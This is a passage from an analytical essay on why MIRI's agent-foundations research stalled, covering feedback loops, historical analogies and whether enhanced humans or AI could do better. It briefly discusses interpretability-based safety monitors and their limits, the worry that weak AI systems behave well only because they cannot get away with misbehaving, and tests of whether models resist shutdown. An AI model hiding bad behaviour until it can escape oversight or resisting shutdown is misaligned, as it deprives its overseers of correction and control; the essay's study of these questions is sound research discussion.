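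Thomas Kwa had the same difficulty on the small team that Soares mentored. In the conversation that Bird Concept and colleagues published, he describes "a severe lack of feedback loops". He asked Soares what else might be worth trying, and they came up with two projects. One was to build a program with readable inner workings that could tell what a pronoun refers to when that takes common sense. The other was to understand how neural networks imitate a style. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months without much progress, then learned that Soares had never been excited about either. Experiments are most useful to theorists when the results could count against their ideas, and Kwa's team had few ideas definite enough to test that way.

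Kwa also mentions researchers at Berkeley who studied how to infer people's goals from their behavior. They too began with a puzzle, because people do this every day even though theorems showed it was impossible in general. They soon moved on to more standard theory and experiments, which Kwa's team never did. He guesses that the Berkeley researchers had a simpler problem. By his account, their research didn't lead anywhere either.

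### Steam engines before thermodynamics

People who think that building comes before theory like to cite the steam engine. In a conversation in late 2021, Ngo told Yudkowsky that deep principles govern engines but hadn't been crucial to building the early ones. Yudkowsky replied that this was "not historically true at all" and that engineers couldn't get steam engines to work until they had the mathematics of heat.

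Thomas Newcomen's engines had been pumping water out of mines for about fifty years before James Watt began to study them closely in 1763. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the outside air pushed the piston into the vacuum. But the water also cooled the cylinder, so reheating the metal used up much of the next charge of steam.

Careful measurement could greatly improve these engines. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) describes how the engineer John Smeaton experimented on a small engine, calculated its load and power, and found better ways to seal the piston and work the valves. In 1775 he replaced two engines at a Cornish mine with one that produced 72 horsepower, compared with their combined 60, and burned about 60% as much coal. He had cut the coal used per horsepower by about half without a new theory of heat.

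Watt's great improvement was to condense the steam in a separate vessel. In the traditional story, he got the idea from his friend Joseph Black, a chemist at Glasgow. Black had discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs when it boils, without getting hotter, and gives up when the steam condenses. Watt had found that steam could heat about six times its own weight of water to the boiling point, but he couldn't see why until Black told him about latent heat.

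But Watt wrote in *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine* that Black's theory "did not lead to the improvements", though it had helped him calculate how much cold water an engine needed. The improvements came from two older facts. Steam condenses on cold surfaces, and water boils at a much lower temperature in a vacuum. Watt credits the second to William Cullen and other experimenters. If the cylinder stayed hot, some of the water inside would boil again and spoil the vacuum, but cooling the cylinder wasted fuel. A separate condenser could be kept cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

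Watt had a motive to play down Black's part, since he was defending his credit for the invention. But Black himself had called Watt its sole inventor, and John Lienhard reports in the University of Houston's *Watt and Black* that historians have come to accept Watt's version.

So Yudkowsky was right that engineers needed to know something about heat, but wrong that the mathematics had to come first. Watt relied on other people's experiments and many measurements of his own, without a general theory of engines. Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, credits Sadi Carnot with founding that science in 1824, 59 years after Watt thought of the condenser. MIRI was trying to produce something like Carnot's theory before anyone had a working engine. That may be possible, but it isn't how the steam engine was developed.

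### What Einstein had to go on

A better example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that he worked it out by thinking hard, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. They say he could find the right answer from the "first quiet whispers" of evidence, while most scientists need the evidence to be much stronger.

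Yudkowsky makes the argument more exact in *Einstein's Arrogance* by measuring evidence in bits, each of which can halve the number of possibilities. Finding the right hypothesis among 1,024 takes 10 bits, and finding it among a million takes about 20. Even brilliant intuition can't reliably find it among a million with 19. So Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single out his equations when he first thought of them.

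The historical record is more complicated. *Untying the Knot* (Janssen and Renn, 2004) describes a notebook in which Einstein considered the right equations about three years before he published them in November 1915. In the spring of 1913 he settled on different ones. He and his friend Michele Besso tested these on the planet Mercury, whose orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than astronomers could explain. The 1913 equations accounted for only 18, but Einstein kept them for two more years. When he repeated the calculation with his new theory in November 1915, he got 43.

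Einstein often said later in life that he had found the equations of general relativity by choosing the most natural mathematics. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, note that his writings from the time don't match this account. His work is the standard example of a theorist working from very little evidence, yet it included a wrong turn that lasted more than two years, and there was a measurement that could distinguish the wrong theory from the right one.

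Einstein also had a mature science to build on. His equations had to agree with Newton's wherever gravity was weak, and with special relativity wherever there was no gravity. A reader commenting on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* adds that physicists have a lot of data without running new experiments. If a new theory of gravity implies that objects should fall away from each other, its inventor knows at once it is wrong. Decision theorists have a weaker check of this kind, since they can reject a theory that leads an agent to take five dollars over ten. But in harder cases, such as the box with the bomb in it, the test is what people think the agent should do, and they disagree.

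More data wouldn't have replaced the thinking. A reader persuaded Kwa to drop his claim that people would have found relativity easily if they had seen satellite clocks drift and detected gravitational waves. Hendrik Lorentz had worked out the key equations of special relativity by 1904, but it still took Einstein to see what they meant. Nobody would have built a gravitational wave detector without the theory that predicts the waves. Similarly, in biology, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger reasoned in 1944 that the molecule of heredity must be as stable as a crystal but without a crystal's repeating pattern, since a repeating pattern can't carry much information. His idea guided Francis Crick and James Watson, but they needed X-ray images to find the structure of DNA.

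### Agents to study since 2022

When MIRI began its program, theorists who wanted to study agents had only people, animals and fairly simple programs to examine. Since 2022, AI companies have released systems that write software, negotiate and pursue assigned goals through many steps, and anyone can pay to experiment on them. The period since then is a rough natural experiment. If the lack of suitable agents was the main obstacle, theorists should have begun to make faster progress.

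Some tests of theory on AI models have gone well. One of the best used computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that physicists began developing in the 1980s. In 2024 Adam Shai and four colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on symbols produced by a random process with three hidden states. An ideal observer can't see the current state, but can revise the probabilities of all three after each symbol. Each set of three probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the points the observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and his colleagues predicted that the network, though trained only to guess the next symbol, would contain this fractal, and they found it in a linear projection of the network's internal activity.

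A researcher replying to Altair described another successful prediction, that language models would be reasonably good, without special training, at continuing the kind of sequences that Solomonoff's ideal predictor is designed for. Peter Bloem then found that first training a model on a similar task made it better at predicting ordinary text. The researcher calls the connection with Solomonoff's theory "very loose".

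The evidence on whether different minds share concepts is mixed. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT compared how language models and image models represent the same things. Better language models matched the image models more closely, which is some evidence that minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. But the match reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it isn't clear how much of the gap is noise.

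John Wentworth, who has worked on this question for years, once tried to close the gap between his theory and practice quickly by building a useful product, but according to Altair's critic, the attempt failed. Two years earlier, Wentworth had written that fast progress in theory and slow progress in practice might mean that a theory was losing touch with reality, though he wasn't yet very worried. A theorist working only on paper never gets this sort of correction, although the failure of one product doesn't refute the theory.

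The two clearest successes concern prediction, and people had precise theories of prediction long before MIRI began. These successes don't bear on how to make an agent corrigible or on what would happen if it took an action that it won't take. Nobody has a definition of either exact enough for an experiment to contradict. Having capable agents has therefore helped little so far with the problems where MIRI was most stuck.

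The natural experiment is also a poor one, because few of the theorists took up experiments. Altair doesn't test current models, and most of the work that MIRI's former researchers have published since 2022 is still mathematics. If they had all spent those years running experiments and still made no progress, that would be much stronger evidence that they hadn't lacked experiments. The closest case is MIRI's private program, which failed even though its researchers ran code, but it was much more ambitious than a test of a theory.

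### When researchers can see everything

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have better access to their subject than almost any other scientists. They can read and change any number in a network and rerun it as often as they like. Kwa said in 2023 that neuroscientists had told him a scanner that could measure individual neurons would do more for their field than any theoretical breakthrough. Neural network researchers already had the equivalent and, in his view, lacked only the software.

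Three years later, a complete explanation still seems far off. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from explaining networks completely to safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team has had more success with tools that translate a network's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but the monitors aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defense.

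This is good evidence that plentiful feedback doesn't guarantee deep understanding. It is weaker evidence about agent foundations, because Anthropic's team was trying to explain particular networks, each with an enormous number of learned details. A general theory of agents could be much simpler than any one agent, just as Carnot's theory is simpler than a drawing of a real engine. The team's partial success also resembles Smeaton's. He used measurements to make engines far better, decades before anyone could explain what limits their efficiency.

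### Can weak systems teach us about strong ones?

MIRI has a further reason to doubt that experiments would have rescued its program. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people usually learn by trying and failing. Humanity usually survives the failures, as it did the alchemists', but they think an error in building a superintelligence would kill everyone. On that view, researchers can experiment safely only on weaker systems, and a weak system may behave well only because it couldn't get away with behaving badly. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, good behavior in today's models might not survive a large increase in ability.

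Watt faced a harmless version of this problem. The engine that first caught his attention was his university's model, which had a cylinder two inches wide and stopped after a few strokes, though full-sized engines ran all day. A cylinder d inches wide has 4/d square inches of wall for every cubic inch of steam, so the model had 18 times as much wall for its steam as an engine with a cylinder three feet wide. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* adds that the metal was also too thick for the model's size. Heating all that metal used up the steam. Large engines wasted steam in the same way, but not enough to stop them. Watt could learn about large engines from the model because he could work out what changed with size.

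Nobody has a similar rule for how an agent's goals change as it becomes more capable. Without one, a test showing that a current model accepts or resists being shut down is hard to interpret. Finding such a rule would be a good project for theorists who want experiments, because AI companies build models in many sizes. A theorist could propose a rule based on the smaller models and check it on the larger ones. The rule might still fail for a system more capable than any that exists, especially if the important change happens suddenly, as MIRI's leaders expect it could.

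## Would abler researchers have succeeded?

Yudkowsky doesn't expect people as they are now to solve alignment, whether they experiment on weak systems or work out a theory on paper. He thinks they need to become more intelligent first, and Soares agrees. A note to MIRI's January 2024 strategy announcement gives their view that "humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". One way they have in mind to raise that level is running copies of human minds on computers.

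### The case for waiting

Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument most fully in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They think alignment is possible, but that people are bad at telling a real solution from one that merely seems right. Alchemists were often sure they were close to making gold, and scientists still cling to favorite theories until experiments force them to give up. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious mistake with a superintelligence to be fatal, so its builders would have to know in advance that their solution works. They say people haven't reached the level where "thinking they have a solution strongly correlates with them actually having a solution".

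Yudkowsky and Soares think people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might reach the level of ability needed. These people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would notice when they were rationalizing, and the ideas they expected to work would work. The plan to enhance human intelligence requires many such people, working for years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares are very unsure that enhancement will succeed, and they say it can't win a race against AI companies, so they want to shut down the development of the most advanced AI first.

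Both men have also based their pessimism on problems that people could fix without making anyone more intelligent. Soares wrote in 2022 that it was "flatly false" that he thought alignment was extraordinarily hard technically. He called it a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, and said he had lost hope because almost nobody was working on the hard parts. Yudkowsky doubts that this civilization would succeed even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, partly because he thinks its academic institutions can't tell real alignment research from bogus research.

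Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote *Logical Induction* with four others, now works on enhancing human intelligence. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification), published under the name tsvibt, he gives Yudkowsky's opinion as one of his reasons for supporting it. He also argues that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. People can often learn such things by trial and error, but he thinks they will get only one try at advanced AI, so they have to work out the theory beforehand. In his view, nobody has the right ideas for that.

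But more people can also supply more ideas. Benson-Tilsen's list of things nobody knows how to do includes curing cancer, and few would conclude that cancer research should stop until researchers can be enhanced. We would expect a shortage of ideas whether MIRI's theorists were too few or not able enough.

### Faster, or possible at all?

People tend to conflate three claims about ability: that abler people make faster progress, that nobody below some threshold of ability will ever succeed, and that MIRI's theorists were about as able as people get.

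Hardly anyone disputes that ability speeds up research. Benson-Tilsen defends enhancement with the reversal test, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to devise. If making everyone less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger from AI, then making everyone more intelligent probably would, because it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the best one. But this argument gives no reason to believe in a threshold of ability. If ability only affects speed, a larger team or more time can make up for a lack of it.

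MIRI's 40 researcher-years on agent foundations are only weak evidence about whether there is a threshold of ability. To use invented numbers, if each year of work by a theorist like MIRI's had a 1% chance of producing the theory, the chance of 40 years without success would be 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. If the theorists were below a threshold, it would be 100%. Someone who began with even odds should therefore now put about 60% on the threshold. If the yearly chance of success were 0.1%, they should put only 51% on it.

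The theorists' partial successes, such as logical induction, are some evidence against a threshold of ability. If there is one, it must apply to some other part of the theory, one that gifted people can't break into manageable steps.

The ability needed to make progress on a problem can also fall as concepts improve. Students today can reason clearly about infinity because they have better concepts than Leibniz had, not because they are abler. Someone arguing with Yudkowsky similarly pointed out that many physicists of the last century couldn't have worked out the basics of quantum mechanics but did useful research once others had. A theory of agents might need only one or two founders of exceptional ability, and ordinary gifted people could then develop it further.

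MIRI's record can't show that its theorists were at the limit of human ability. Their credentials were good but not extraordinary. Even if only one person in a million could match the best of them at this work, that would be about 8,000 people alive today. If only one in 100 million could, it would be about 80. MIRI recruited mainly from a small community, so it had little chance of finding most of these people, and it can't know how they would have done. Yudkowsky and Soares believe even an Einstein would fall short, but they can't have learned this from MIRI's theorists.

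### Can people tell when they are wrong?

The record is more useful for testing their central premise, that people can't tell real solutions from apparent ones. Some of it supports that premise. At the end of 2019 Soares felt that the private research was making progress, but a year later he called it largely a failure. The flaws in the grain of truth paper lasted nine years.

MIRI's theorists rarely claimed to have solved a problem when they hadn't. They called logical induction a partial solution, admitted the gap in functional decision theory, and reported that no design for the shutdown button met all their requirements. In their published work, they had much more trouble finding solutions than recognizing when they lacked one. But they never had a complete proposal for aligning an AI, so we don't know whether they would have spotted the flaw in a convincing one.

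Intelligence may not be the best protection against this kind of error. Isaac Newton studied alchemy for more than twenty years. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they want people abler than Newton. But chemists eventually gave up alchemy without becoming more intelligent. They weighed what went into a reaction and what came out, and published results that others could repeat. That remedy requires safe experiments, which Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment researchers won't have when it matters.

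A group that has failed also has a motive to believe that nobody could have succeeded. That is easier to accept than having hired badly or chosen the wrong approach, and only solving the problem would refute it. MIRI's leaders deserve some credit for including themselves among the people who aren't able enough, and for giving up work they had spent years on. They know better than outsiders what they tried and where they got stuck, but they would need other evidence to know that everyone else would get stuck there too.

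MIRI's earlier judgments of difficulty are another reason for doubt. Wei Dai, who made early progress on the kind of decision theory MIRI studied, says that in 2011 he was already arguing for enhancing people first. MIRI disagreed, and he thought it was too confident that it could quickly build and align an advanced AI itself. In 2024 he thought it was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment is. He put the chance of disaster from alignment failure at about 50%, which he considered more than enough reason to pause AI development.

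### What would enhanced researchers do differently?

Kosoy asked Yudkowsky how he expected enhanced people to solve the problem, if not by clever theory and safe experiments on weak systems. Yudkowsky answered that they could solve it however they liked, once they had stopped counting on things that sometimes fail. He had guesses about methods, but said "any group that still needs my hints should wait and augment harder".

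This answer is coherent, since you can expect a grandmaster to beat you at chess without being able to predict the moves. But people expect that because grandmasters have beaten many others, whereas nobody has seen an enhanced researcher solve anything. Withholding the hints also makes the theory harder to test, because we can't find out whether people today could use them. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that Yudkowsky had already published over a million words on how to approach such problems. Another reader asked whether anyone had read them all and come to understand his approach. The defender's best example was Soares, who had also worked with Yudkowsky directly.

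Someone would also have to decide whether to trust the enhanced researchers' solution. Yudkowsky and Soares object to letting AI systems solve alignment partly because people couldn't check the answer, but people couldn't check an answer from much abler researchers either. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enhanced people would have essentially human brains and emotions, and that careful selection, slow enhancement and a well-designed institution could keep them trustworthy. This makes deliberate deception less likely but doesn't protect against honest mistakes, so ordinary people would have to judge the researchers by how often they had been right about other things.

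In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum discussion, Dai raised the broader worry that humanity's competence at strategy is far behind its technical ability, even among the people who noticed the danger from AI early. His example was that nobody wrote down the distinction between legible and illegible safety problems until late 2025. Legible problems are ones that company leaders can recognize, and so are likely to fix before releasing a system. Dai also thinks that people are easily persuaded of bad philosophy, and he puts the chance of disaster at about 50% even if they solve alignment. Researchers who were better at mathematics but no wiser might make this worse.

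Benson-Tilsen replies to this kind of objection that judgment and wisdom are difficult mental tasks too, so they should benefit from more brainpower. That is plausible, but he doesn't show that they would improve as quickly as technical skill. If they improved more slowly, enhancement could first produce people who are better at building dangerous AI.

Researchers may also be able to achieve much more without enhancement if they are trained for longer. A reader of the 2024 announcement noted that students often spend three or four years on a bachelor's degree and another two on a master's, and suggested trying something of that length before giving up. MIRI never tried this. Its summer programs and internships lasted weeks or months, and the small team under Soares had only a part-time mentor. A five-year course with close supervision would cost little compared with enhancing a generation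 of researchers, and it could start now.

### How much depended on one or two people?

If rare ability was the main requirement, a few people should have produced most of MIRI's results. To some extent they did. Garrabrant had the central idea of logical induction, invented Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, and co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. But Slepnev found the proof behind FairBot, Fallenstein and Kumar built the theorem prover, and Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism. Garrabrant also had more time than most of his colleagues because he stayed at MIRI longer.

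Output is very uneven in most sciences. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of people with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every hundred people with one paper, about 25 had two and one had ten. So we would expect one or two of MIRI's theorists to stand out even if there were no threshold. On the hardest problems, such as what would follow from an action the agent won't take, Garrabrant got stuck along with everyone else. Someone much abler might have got further, but the differences among MIRI's own researchers give little reason to expect it.

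### Did anyone ask the best mathematicians?

The obvious test would be to persuade leading mathematicians to try. In 2022 a LessWrong user called P. asked whether anyone had approached Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. P. knew of no serious attempt. Yudkowsky had said that MIRI would "absolutely pay him" if Tao wanted to work on the problem. But he said MIRI's advisors always told him that money can't get people like Tao to work on things that don't interest them, and that MIRI had found this true of university professors. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had mentioned the idea to Tao but said he hadn't quite told Tao the full plan.

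P. posted a draft email to Tao and asked for objections. Readers found it pushy and suggested sending technical arguments instead of telling Tao that important people wanted his help. P. then heard that somebody with a better chance would contact Tao soon, and began looking for other candidates. Nothing public seems to have come of it.

One reader doubted the advisors' claim about money, pointing out that Abhinav Kumar, who helped find the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, had left MIT for a hedge fund, and that Huawei had recruited four Fields medalists. The reader also noted that Scott Aaronson had said he might be willing to spend a year on alignment. Aaronson soon announced that he would spend a year at OpenAI, where his best-known project was a way to watermark text written by AI, which is useful but isn't agent foundations research.

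By 2026 AI was proving theorems that could have made a mathematician's career, and mathematicians were turning to AI companies on their own. The mathematician who started the *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* discussion wrote that some were as gifted as Critch and Christiano and had run leading research groups for decades, yet were joining OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about the risk of extinction.

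Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported that he was leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI and considered AI safety the most important issue of our time. In September, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Tsimerman would be scientific director of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to quantify the risks of AI. So at least one mathematician of this rank now works on AI safety, though not on MIRI's problems.

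MIRI's former researchers may not know how to use abler people. In the same 2026 discussion, Benson-Tilsen said he didn't think it was feasible to point newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. He joked that perhaps only a special genius like himself could understand it. He then suggested that people are overconfident, or won't live with an unresolved question for years, or that "maybe we’re just not high g enough", where g means general intelligence. Another reader thought that many of the problems were either ill-defined or too hard. For example, a theory of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true has to describe something that doesn't exist, so someone must first decide what properties it should have.

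Fields medalists can't start on a problem that nobody can explain, so their lack of results is no evidence about their ability. Levine is trying to make the problems easier to approach. His survey for mathematicians has grown into a public collection of open problems, with more than 100 pages of AI-generated material.

### AI as the abler researcher

AI offers another way to find out whether ability was the obstacle. In March 2026 somebody asked in *AI for agent foundations etc* how useful AI was for this research. One respondent, evidently John Wentworth, answered that David Lorell tried to hand work to a language model about once a day. According to this reply, the models were good at finding known facts and occasionally completed a dense but conceptually simple proof, but were "almost always useless" for anything new.

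By that summer Wentworth was more impressed. He and Lorell had offered rewards for settling two conjectures about natural latents. A natural latent is a hidden variable that captures what different parts of a system have in common. The temperature of a gas is an example, because you can measure it in either half of a container, and once you know it, the details of one half give you almost no more information about the other. Lorell used AI to write a Lean proof of one conjecture, that if there is a natural latent with some randomness, there is also one without randomness. Grisha Pochuev, also with AI's help, found a counterexample to the other, and Wentworth judged the counterexample to be worth $300. Wentworth said AI was now speeding up important parts of their work, though it was not close to doing all the core parts.

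Both were precise questions, like the famous conjectures that AI settled that autumn. No one seems to have publicly reported giving the systems behind those proofs the five-and-ten problem, or asking them to define corrigibility. A better question to start with is the one on Levine's list about how long two FairBots have to search before they cooperate. A first step would be to work out how much longer the proof guaranteed by Löb's theorem can be than the proof it starts from. Duclaux and colleagues already have software that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs.

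Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that could solve problems the best researchers can't would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous. Their other objection is that nobody could check its answer. This applies to a definition of corrigibility, which people would still have to judge, but not to a theorem that Lean can verify.

Experiments with AI models could test the claims about ability better than MIRI's history can. Researchers can give weaker and stronger models the same problem, tools and budget, which they can't do with people. If the weaker models also succeed when they get a larger budget, more work can make up for less ability. If they fail at every budget and a stronger model succeeds, the problem may require a minimum level of ability. And if the strongest models propose many attractive definitions that experts can't choose between, Yudkowsky and Soares will have been right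 that the hard part is recognizing a solution.

Resolution, the nonprofit that hired Garrabrant and Demski, is well placed to try this. It is investing heavily in automating its research and expects theory to give it better ways to choose research directions. It plans to seek more funding once it has shown that partly automated theory and experiments can succeed.
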